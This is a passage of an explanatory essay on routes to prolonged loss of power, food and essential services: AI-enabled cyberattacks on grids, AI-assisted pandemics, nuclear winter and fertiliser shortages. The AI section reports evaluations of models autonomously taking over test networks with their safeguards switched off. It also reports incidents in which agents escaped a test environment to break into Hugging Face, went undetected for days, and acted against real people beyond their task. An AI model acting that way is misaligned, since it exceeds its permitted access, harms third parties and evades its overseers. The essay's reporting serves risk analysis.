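In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a test network that includes industrial controls, because it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers. Soon afterwards, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of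 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses some sceptics' view that Anthropic had exaggerated the dangers of Mythos Preview. AISI doesn't sell models, so its results are better evidence than a developer's announcement.

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had taken over the range in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

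Zero Energy simulates a business doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company as its name suggests. The models' goal was to take administrative control of part of its network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

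Other features of the test may have understated what the models can do. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that bigger budgets or a human guide could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI can reliably breach any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

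There is less evidence about power and water systems. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated industrial systems, and the three best produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos said the work did not show AI carrying out an attack without human direction. The company also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells security to the industries it was warning.

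### AI in real break-ins

AI agents have already entered real systems without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were apparently trying to do well in a test of their hacking skills. According to *Part 2*, an andmagazine opinion newsletter that draws on OpenAI's account and an outside investigation, OpenAI did not detect the activity until several days after the attack ended.

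During one of AISI's cyber tests, agents "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task" (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened their internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

People have also used AI in deliberate attacks. In January 2026 attackers used Claude to help identify monitoring screens at a Mexican water utility, but they failed to reach the controls. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister said the attack appeared to be AI-enabled, though the investigation was unfinished, and that benefit and pension payments went out as normal.

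The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. It said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Most of these attacks were therefore AI-accelerated. *Time To Get Prepared?*, an alarmist piece by the newsletter writer Michael Snyder that nonetheless cites official warnings, reports a more worrying sign. In August, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written code against industrial controllers of a kind found in power, water and food plants. Nobody had reported widespread outages as a result.

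### From a breached network to a lasting blackout

None of these tests or incidents came close to blacking out a country for months. To do that, attackers would have to:

1. break into many power companies while their security teams fought back;
2. get from office computers to the equipment that controls the power;
3. destroy machinery that is hard to replace, at many sites;
4. stop crews from restoring service by hand.

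Zero Energy is evidence about the first of these, but it left out the security teams. Cooling Tower is weak evidence about the second. AISI's published results do not cover the others, which determined the outcome in Ukraine.

AI would probably help attackers most by letting them try more targets at once. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities. At $168 a run, one attempt on each would cost about $500,000, which a government or a large criminal gang could easily afford. Most attempts might fail, because real networks vary and people defend them. If many succeeded, the outage could be very wide but last only hours or days, as long as the transformers survived.

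According to Snyder, the research organisation GovAI has considered a scenario in which an AI cyberattack cuts power to 100 million Americans for a week and costs $100 billion. Its researchers thought smaller attacks more likely. The American grid is divided into regions, which makes a nationwide blackout harder to cause. A week without power would kill people, especially in winter, but would not by itself be a civilisational collapse.

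Criminals usually want money, so they have little reason to cause a blackout lasting months, which would leave the victim unable to pay. A hostile state might want a long blackout, but mainly in a war, and it would risk retaliation. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals much. Fear of retaliation would not necessarily restrain AI agents acting on their own, however.

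The gap could still narrow quickly. The success on Zero Energy came only eight months after the first success on The Last Ones. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, although most such attacks do not cause power cuts.

### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tried this on its own systems. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. American agencies told organisations to install the fix immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

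Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Haigh wants organisations to fix serious ones within hours, but a power company may run decades-old equipment that it cannot switch off for an update without cutting some customers' supply. Attackers can use a newly published flaw the same day. AI may therefore help well-staffed technology companies more than small utilities, at least until somebody pays to replace the old equipment.

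The defences that would do most to keep an outage short would help whether it was caused by an AI agent, a missile or a storm. Ukraine got its power back in hours because its staff could run the substations by hand, so utilities need to keep and practise that skill as they automate. Haigh advises organisations to make sure they can cut off infected systems while keeping critical services running. Petermann and colleagues suggested local grids that could run separately from the national one, petrol stations with their own generators, and one shop equipped for disasters for every 10,000 people.

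### A pandemic that keeps workers at home

A severe pandemic would keep essential workers from their jobs, though it would not damage equipment such as transformers. Power companies need control-room operators and repair crews, waterworks need technicians, and shops need lorry drivers. Some would fall ill or die, while others would stay home to look after their families or to avoid infection. Neighbouring regions could not easily lend workers, because they would have the same shortage.

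Small specialist teams are the most vulnerable to absences. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a control room has ten qualified operators and needs at least six of them. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being absent, independently of the others, the chance of having too few is about 3 per cent. Doubling the chance of absence to 40 per cent raises the chance of having too few to about 37 per cent. Colleagues infect one another, so the risk of losing several at once would be higher.

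COVID-19 only weakly tested whether essential services can keep running through a pandemic, because it killed a small proportion of working-age people. Electricity and water mostly stayed on, and New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site in the spring of 2020 to keep them from catching the virus. A disease that killed a large share of healthy adults might frighten far more people into staying home. Protective equipment, stocks of spare parts and extra trained staff would help keep services running, whatever the origin of the disease.

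AI could contribute to this route by helping somebody create or improve the pathogen. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a chain from a capable AI model, through the release of a biological weapon, to mass casualties. Chin noted that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to such weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the think tank RAND has also described an AI-assisted biological attack carried out by people rather than autonomous AI. The same article reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such research can also serve vaccine development, so the request does not prove that somebody was planning an attack.

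In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices a set of tasks that together resembled the laboratory work involved in making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (about 7 per cent) in the other group.

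The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that the models tested did not have a very large effect on novices. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, or about trained biologists, who would need less help with the practical work.

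Developers' own risk classifications are more cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its models as "High" risk in biology because it could not rule out that they would meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies use these judgements about their own products to decide which safeguards a model needs, not to estimate how likely anyone is to start a pandemic or how many workers would stay home if someone did.

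## How burning cities could cut harvests worldwide

A nuclear war could ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in it, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight around the world for years. Scientists call the resulting cold and darkness nuclear winter. A blackout or a pandemic, by comparison, would cut food supplies mainly in the places it hit.

AI matters here only insofar as it affects whether a nuclear war happens and how large it grows. A war that burned ten cities might barely affect the climate, while one that burned hundreds could starve billions of people.

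Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so most of what scientists know about it comes from computer models, which they can partly check against wildfires and volcanic eruptions. American bombers burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, and no cooling from those fires stands out in temperature records. But the fires burned over several months and covered a much smaller area than the fires in a large nuclear war would.

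### From a detonation to a failed harvest

The heat of a nuclear explosion can set fire to buildings several kilometres away. The shock wave, which arrives a little later, can blow out some of these fires, but it also leaves smouldering rubble and starts new fires, for instance by breaking gas pipes. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, notes that scientists poorly understand how the two effects combine. The fires affect the climate far more than the mushroom cloud does, because they can give off many times as much material.

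Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, many fires can merge into a single mass fire called a firestorm, as happened in Hiroshima. A firestorm draws in air from all sides and sends a strong column of smoke upwards. A common rule of thumb is that it needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. In a less densely built city or a stronger wind, the fire is more likely to spread along the ground as a front, like a grass fire.

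The higher smoke rises, the longer it stays in the air. Rain and snow wash most soot out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. This layer is about 12 km deep on average. In the stratosphere, the next layer up, there is almost no rain and the air mixes very little from top to bottom, so soot can stay for years.

Soot can also lift itself, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. In August 2017, wildfires in western Canada sent smoke up to about 12 km. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu, Toon and colleagues, 2019) found that the smoke then climbed to 23 km within two months, and that satellites could still detect it more than eight months after the fires. It disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed some of its organic matter. The smoke contained at most about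 0.02 Tg of soot, and a nuclear war could send up hundreds of times as much.

Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, especially in the summer monsoons that much of Asia's farming depends on. The smoke and gases from the explosions also damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light could reach crops as the smoke thins.

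A cooler summer can ruin a harvest even if it never gets as cold as winter. Crops grow more slowly in the cold, so they may not ripen before the autumn frost, and a few cold nights around flowering can leave a rice plant with hardly any grain. Farmers in Canada, Russia and northern China are more vulnerable than farmers in the tropics because their growing season is already short.

### Estimating the soot

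Researchers estimate how much soot a war would put into the stratosphere (the "source term" of a climate model) by multiplying four quantities:

soot injection = burned area × fuel burned per area × soot fraction × fraction lofted

The soot fraction is the share of burned fuel that becomes soot, and the fraction lofted is the share of that soot that reaches the upper atmosphere.

Here is an illustration with round numbers, which is not a forecast. Suppose a war starts 100 fires of 90 km² each. That is roughly the area a 100-kiloton weapon would burn if area grows in proportion to explosive power. (The Hiroshima bomb had a power of about 15 kilotons and burned about 13 km².)

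1. The fires cover 9,000 km², or 9 billion square metres.
2. If 30 kg of fuel burns on each square metre, the total is 270 billion kg, or 270 Tg.
3. If 2 per cent of that becomes soot, the fires produce 5.4 Tg.
4. If 80 per cent of the soot is lofted, 4.3 Tg reaches the upper atmosphere. If only 10 per cent is lofted, the figure is 0.54 Tg.

The higher figure is close to the smallest case in the main famine study, and the lower one is about a tenth of that case. The university researchers who have done most of the work on nuclear winter usually assume that rain removes a fifth of the soot as it rises, leaving 80 per cent. In simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, the share left was nearer 6 per cent.

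Errors in the four quantities multiply too. If each quantity could plausibly be half or double the best guess, the result could be up to 16 times too high or too low. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a typical error would be more like a factor of four. But the quantities are probably not independent, since a district with more fuel would burn hotter and might also send its smoke higher.

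### Crops and fish under six amounts of soot

The best-known estimates of the famine come from a 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and Alan Robock of Rutgers University and eight colleagues. They assumed that a certain mass of soot had already reached the stratosphere, rather than simulating the fires, and calculated how it would affect the weather, crops and fish.

The researchers used six amounts of soot. The smallest, 5 Tg, represents a war between India and Pakistan with the arsenals of 2008. The next four represent wars between the same countries in 2025, with the larger arsenals that other researchers projected in 2019. The largest, 150 Tg, represents a war whose targets include cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe.

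The last two columns of the table show the second year after the war, assuming that people eat half the grain farmers normally feed to animals and that countries stop trading food.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons exploded on cities | Killed directly | Change in food calories worldwide | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
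| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.34 billion |

The climate model assumed a week-long war in mid-May. The average temperature of the world's farmland fell by up to 1.5°C in the 5 Tg case and up to 14.8°C in the 150 Tg case. The cooling peaked within two years and lasted more than ten. For comparison, the whole world was about 5°C colder than today during the last Ice Age. Joshua Coupe, who led an earlier study of the 150 Tg case, told Eos that about 75 per cent less sunlight would reach the ground and global rainfall would drop by about 58 per cent.

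Xia and colleagues then fed this weather into a crop model that covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. In the 5 Tg case, these crops produced an average of 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any in the United Nations' records, which go back to 1961. The loss reached about 50 per cent in the 47 Tg case. In the 150 Tg case it reached about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years, so the worst harvests would come well after most countries had eaten their reserves.

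Fish could not make up the difference. In a fishery model, losses were smaller at sea than on land because the oceans cool slowly, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 per cent of the world's food calories. Farm animals could not make up the difference either, because the grass and grain they eat would also grow poorly.

The losses would be very uneven. If farmers in the 47 Tg case kept their animals, the food available in the second year would fall by 91 per cent in Russia, 86 per cent in the United States and 84 per cent in China, but only by 22 per cent in India and 20 per cent in Pakistan. India and Pakistan, which had fought the war, would lose much less of their food to the cold than countries thousands of kilometres away, but they would also have burnt cities, fallout and wrecked roads. The study did not include these effects.

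In the 150 Tg case, most countries could not provide enough calories to keep an average person alive even at rest. Australia was the main exception. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and in the model its spring wheat yields either rose in the cold or fell only slightly. New Zealand also did better than most countries.

### What the death estimates assume

Xia and colleagues concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They estimated these deaths indirectly, by giving 1,911 calories a day to as many people as each country's food could support and assuming that everyone else would get nothing and die. This is the most efficient way to divide the food within a country. A real government would probably do worse, because some people would hoard food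 and some regions would be hard to reach.

The assumption about trade, that every country would stop exporting food, is much more pessimistic. It matters most in the smaller wars. In the 5 Tg case, the world as a whole would have more food for people than before, because they would eat grain previously fed to animals. The 255 million would go hungry because no country would export its surplus. The researchers calculated that a complete halt to trade in 2010, without any war or cooling, would have left about 5 per cent of people, roughly 350 million, short of food.

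If food were shared equally across the world, the 5 Tg case would leave enough for everyone without any other change, and the 16 Tg case would if households also halved their waste. Even in the 47 Tg case, there would be enough if people also ate all the crops normally fed to animals and wasted nothing. In the 150 Tg case, there would be too little food under every assumption the researchers tried. Equal sharing is unlikely. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world grew more than enough food for everyone.

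The study also left out several things that could make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, stronger ultraviolet light, radioactive contamination and sudden killing frosts. It left out others that could make the famine milder, such as farmers switching to hardier crops, people eating substitute foods and a smaller population needing less food. The researchers assumed that all stored food would be gone by the end of the first year, but strict rationing could make some of it last longer.

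The study's results are uncertain partly because it used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and ran the climate model only once for each case above 5 Tg. Its estimates of crop losses are probably not too high, because researchers found a larger average loss when they ran six other crop models on the 5 Tg case. But scientists built most crop models for today's climate or a warmer one, so nobody knows how accurate any of them would be after a sudden drop of ten degrees.

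Finally, the figure of 2 billion deaths for a war between India and Pakistan comes only from the 37 and 47 Tg cases, which involve 250 and 500 weapons of 100 kilotons. India and Pakistan have roughly 350 warheads between them, and most estimates put the typical warhead well below 100 kilotons. The two countries couldn't fight the larger war today, and the smaller one would require them to use about 70 per cent of their warheads, all on cities. The 5 and 16 Tg cases look more realistic, and they leave between a quarter of a billion and almost a billion people without food.

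### The Los Alamos challenge

All of these estimates depend on soot reaching the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues at Los Alamos tested whether it would. They studied the same war as the 5 Tg case, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons of 15 kilotons.

Earlier studies had started with soot already high in the air. The Los Alamos team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then used the result in a climate model. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than earlier studies had assumed, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier work, mostly affected the far north, and was no longer statistically detectable after five years.

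The team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed 9 to 13 km up, and this time the cooling was similar to that in earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high enough. Hess (2020) compared them in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* and traced their disagreement to the soot that goes into the climate models and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a dense city.

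In 2019 Robock and two colleagues published a critique, and the Los Alamos team responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* The table lists the main points.

| Objection to the Los Alamos study | Los Alamos reply |
|---|---|
| The simulated district had too little fuel. | The team ran more simulations with a range of fuel loads. |
| The wind was too strong for a firestorm. | At 2.4 metres per second, the surface wind was below the limit for one. |
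| The model left out the heat that water vapour releases when it forms clouds. | This needs more research. |
| The simulated fire was too short, at 40 minutes. | Most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes early. |
| No firestorm formed. | That is true, but firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where concrete buildings dominate. |

The objection about fuel arose because the team modelled its fire on an area around a country club in Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the centre of Mumbai or Karachi. Fuel matters a lot in this scenario because the bombs are small. To put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 100 fires the size of Hiroshima's would have to burn about 240 kg per square metre, assuming the same soot fraction and 80 per cent lofting as in the illustration above. That is eight times the illustration's figure, and only a very densely built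 city could supply that much fuel.

The Los Alamos team later simulated much denser fuel. Even at more than 700 kg per square metre, only about 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere. The team had counted all the burned fuel as soot to get an upper limit on the effect. If only a few per cent of the fuel became soot, as the university researchers assume, the simulated fires would have produced far less than 3.7 Tg.

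The missing water vapour is a more serious weakness. When moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. Other researchers have since simulated firestorm plumes in dry and moist air. The moist plumes reached the stratosphere, while the dry ones had at most half the extra warmth they needed to get there. A model without this heat will tend to keep smoke too low, however much fuel it burns. But the same clouds produce rain, which washes soot out, and nobody knows how much would reach the stratosphere.

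A study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that both sides could be right about different places. According to ZME Science, the study found that fires in suburbs would have little or no effect on the climate, but fires in dense cities could cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, about three times the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The cooling from city fires is close to the university researchers' result for 5 Tg.

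Both sides also claim support from real fires. Xia and colleagues say that smoke from Canadian fires in 2017, and later from Australian ones, gives them more confidence in their simulations. Reisner and colleagues say that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions support their conclusion that significant cooling after such a war is highly unlikely. The wildfires show that smoke can reach the stratosphere and keep rising there, but they are a poor guide to what fraction of a burning city's smoke would get that far, because a city has different fuel, makes more soot and may burn in different weather.

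The Los Alamos results also don't rule out a nuclear winter after a much larger war. The original study covered 100 small weapons. Even if only 6 per cent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, thousands of larger weapons could still put a dangerous amount there, depending on how many hit cities.

### What the National Academies concluded

In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review of the science, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout.

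The committee did propose four scenarios for other researchers to model:

- an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major nuclear powers;
- a more limited strategic exchange of 400 warheads;
- a war between regional powers with 150 warheads;
- a single detonation.

These scenarios assume that countries would use about half their weapons and keep the rest to deter other enemies. They are far smaller than the wars scientists considered during the Cold War. An American study in 1985 assumed 25,100 explosions, according to the National Academies.

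The largest scenario also has fewer than half as many warheads as the 150 Tg case in Xia's study. That case comes from *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, a 2008 Physics Today article by Toon, Robock and Turco, in which the United States aims 1,100 weapons at Russia and another 1,100 at China. The committee wants future studies to use a realistic mix of urban and other targets. A warhead that hits a missile silo surrounded by wheat fields produces much less soot than one that hits a city. The estimate of 5 billion deaths is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical outcome of a war between great powers.

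A smaller war of this kind could still be catastrophic. According to Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, a third of the American and Russian arsenals of 2007 could have produced 50 Tg of soot. Soot spreads around the world regardless of who fights the war, so food losses would resemble those in the 47 Tg case, which leaves 2.5 billion people with nothing to eat. That estimate, too, assumes that most of the soot reaches the stratosphere.

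The National Academies committee's main finding is that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosions to the harvest. A small uncertainty about the number of explosions combines with a larger one about the fires and another about the smoke, so the harvest is more uncertain than any of them. The committee found that scientists understand the climate system relatively well, but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn, how ecosystems would react and what people would do.

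Researchers still lack much basic information about how cities would burn. They don't have good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities, which contain more concrete and plastic than the cities of 1945. They also don't know how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or whether firefighters could do anything useful after an attack. The proportions of soot and organic matter in the smoke are uncertain too, and they affect how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how long it lasts.

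Because of these gaps, Xia's estimates hold only if the assumed amount of soot reaches the stratosphere and food trade stops. The damage could be larger or smaller than estimated, so the uncertainty isn't a reason to assume that it would be small.

The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. This could be especially useful because the two sides have mostly used different inputs. If both simulated the same city with the same fuel and weather, it would be much easier to see whether their fire models disagree.

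### Charges of bias

University scientists mostly find that nuclear war would badly damage the climate, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly play down the danger or stress the uncertainty. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that this split is no coincidence, because the laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear weapons and nuclear winter undermines one of the weapons' main uses. If smoke from the enemy's cities ruined the attacker's own harvests, even a successful first strike would be a disaster for the attacker. Robock and his colleague Brian Toon call this "self-assured destruction".

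The argument dates from the early 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, used it to argue against a first strike. Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore and a strong supporter of nuclear weapons, called him a "propagandizer". Teller said nobody knew enough to be sure the climate would cool, though he did not directly deny that it might.

Ross also says that the laboratories today have far more resources than the universities but do not collaborate with university scientists, who first hear about the laboratories' work at conferences or in journals. He quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, who told the National Academies committee that the issue affects national security and that scientists need to be "very even handed". Ross replies that being even-handed does not mean preferring moderate estimates to severe ones.

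The Los Alamos team's answer is mainly technical. It says its study was the first to use physics-based models to calculate how soot forms and rises, where others had assumed a starting height. This is a fair point, since the committee also wants researchers to stop relying on simple assumptions about height. The university scientists can answer that a more detailed model is no improvement if it simulates the wrong fire, and that they are now surveying real buildings to find out how much fuel cities contain.

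The university research also involves people and funders with a stake in the debate. Robock campaigns publicly for nuclear disarmament. His group has received money from the US government's National Science Foundation, the charity Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against nuclear weapons. The US agency that runs the weapons laboratories partly funded the Los Alamos study. Ross published his article in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which also has a position on nuclear weapons.

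These interests are a good reason to examine each side's assumptions closely, but we can't tell from them which side is right about the smoke. The pattern also has exceptions. Livermore found that fires in dense cities could noticeably cool the world, and Los Alamos admitted that its treatment of moisture needed more work. Ross himself accepts that some criticism of the university scientists is fair.

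### New data and the UN panel

The university group's estimates of crop losses became easier to test in 2026, when Cheryl Harrison and colleagues, including Xia and Robock, published the results of their climate and impact models in a form other researchers can use. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria also has a project on food shortages after a nuclear war. Even if crop models agreed, that would not settle how much soot gets into the stratosphere.

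The next major review will come from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in December 2024. The panel will examine the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale, in the UN's first such study since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained.

The panel is due to report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an international group of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, describes the panel's work as under way in November 2026. A single estimate of deaths would hide the disagreement about smoke, so it would be more useful for the panel to publish separate results for high and low lofting, each with and without food trade.

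## How the loss of fertiliser, fuel and trade cuts the food supply

Modern farms rely on fertiliser, fuel, pesticides, machinery and electricity, and most countries import at least some of their food. A war that interrupts these supplies can cause hunger far from the fighting, even if no smoke blocks the sun and cools the climate. Xia and colleagues did not count food lost this way in their estimates of famine after a nuclear war, so it would add to the food lost to the cold.

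The supply of nitrogen fertiliser is especially easy to disrupt. By common estimates, about half of the world's people depend on food grown with it. Factories make ammonia from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen from natural gas, then turn much of the ammonia into urea, which can be shipped as dry granules. Nitrogen fertiliser costs least to make where gas is cheap, so a few regions supply much of what is traded worldwide. A blocked sea route or a jump in the price of gas can therefore leave farmers short.

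### Why harvests fall months later

A fertiliser shortage usually affects the food supply in this order:

1. A war closes a port or strait, or factories lose their gas, and fertiliser prices rise within days.
2. Importers and farmers use up the stocks they already have.
3. At the next planting, farmers apply less fertiliser, sow late or switch to a crop that needs less. Expensive diesel adds to their costs.
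4. The crop yields less when farmers harvest it, typically four to ten months later.
5. Exporting countries restrict sales to protect their own consumers.
6. Importers compete for what is left, and the poorest buy less.

How soon a fertiliser shortage reduces the harvest depends on the time of year. Farmers in Europe and North America sow winter wheat in autumn, spread most of the nitrogen in spring and harvest the crop in summer. A shortage in March can reduce that summer's harvest, but a shortage in June will not affect the harvest until the following year. Crops need nitrogen while they are growing, so fertiliser that arrives six weeks late may be useless for that season, though the same delay between seasons might do little harm.

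Grain reserves add a further delay. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the world's food reserves would last four to seven months. Food prices can therefore stay fairly stable for months after farmers start to run short of fertiliser or fuel.

### Losing some fertiliser and losing all of it

Each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds less to a crop than the one before. This invented curve gives the yield Y in tonnes of grain per hectare, where N is kilograms of nitrogen per hectare:

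Y = 4 + 0.04N − 0.0001N²

With 100 kg of nitrogen, the yield is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.0 tonnes. With 70 kg, it is 4 + 2.8 − 0.49, or about 6.3 tonnes, so cutting fertiliser by 30 per cent lowers the yield by only 10 per cent. With no fertiliser, the yield is 4.0 tonnes, 43 per cent less than with 100 kg.

A farmer who gives up the first 30 kg of nitrogen loses about 23 kg of grain for each kilogram, and one who also gives up the other 70 kg loses 33 kg of grain for each of those. Farmers can therefore get through a mild shortage fairly well, but losing all their fertiliser does more damage per kilogram.

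The size of the harvest loss also depends on how the shortage is shared. Suppose 100 identical farms together lose 30 per cent of their fertiliser. If every farm cuts back equally, the total harvest falls by 10 per cent. If 70 farms buy all they want and 30 get none, the total falls by 13 per cent, because those 30 farms each lose 43 per cent of their crop. Markets tend to produce the second outcome, because farmers who cannot pay get no fertiliser.

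Sri Lanka went through a sudden, near-total cut in synthetic fertiliser. Its government banned imports in April 2021 and lifted most of the ban that November, too late for many rice farmers. The next main rice harvest was more than a third smaller than the one before.

Real fields differ from the curve in several ways. Soil holds some nitrogen from earlier years, so the first harvest without fertiliser may be better than the curve predicts and later ones worse. Bacteria help soybeans get most of their nitrogen from the air. A crop short of water gains little from extra fertiliser.

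### Farming without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped. They list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic that frightens essential workers into staying home. AI could contribute to the last two, but no known cyberattack has caused an outage anywhere near that large.

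The team divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km wide at the equator. For each square it collected data on yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. It also collected data on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. It then fitted a statistical model to 80 per cent of the squares and tested it on the rest:

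ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is one of the inputs or conditions, and each β is the strength of its effect. Because the model adds effects on the logarithm of yield, the effects on yield itself multiply. If losing either irrigation or machinery alone left 80 per cent of a crop, losing both would leave 64 per cent.

Finally, the researchers reduced the inputs and calculated new yields. In the first year, farmers use existing stocks, which include enough diesel to run the world's farm machinery for about a year but only about 12 per cent of the nitrogen fertiliser normally used in that time. Electric irrigation pumps stop, and people slaughter most farm animals for food. From the second year there is no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, one for every five hectares, and their manure supplies about 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

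| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent after that, while Europe and South America lose about 25 and then 44 per cent. The loss reaches 75 per cent in parts of central Europe. Asia loses about 32 per cent on average over the two phases and Africa about 26 per cent. Africa loses least because many of its farmers already use few inputs and get low yields. But many African countries import grain, so their people could still go hungry.

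No fall in food production on this scale has happened since modern records began. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that in a typical country, the worst fall in crop production between 1961 and 2023 was about 30 per cent, usually because of drought. Worldwide falls of more than 5 per cent were rare because good harvests in some countries made up for bad ones in others, but they could not do so after a worldwide loss of industry.

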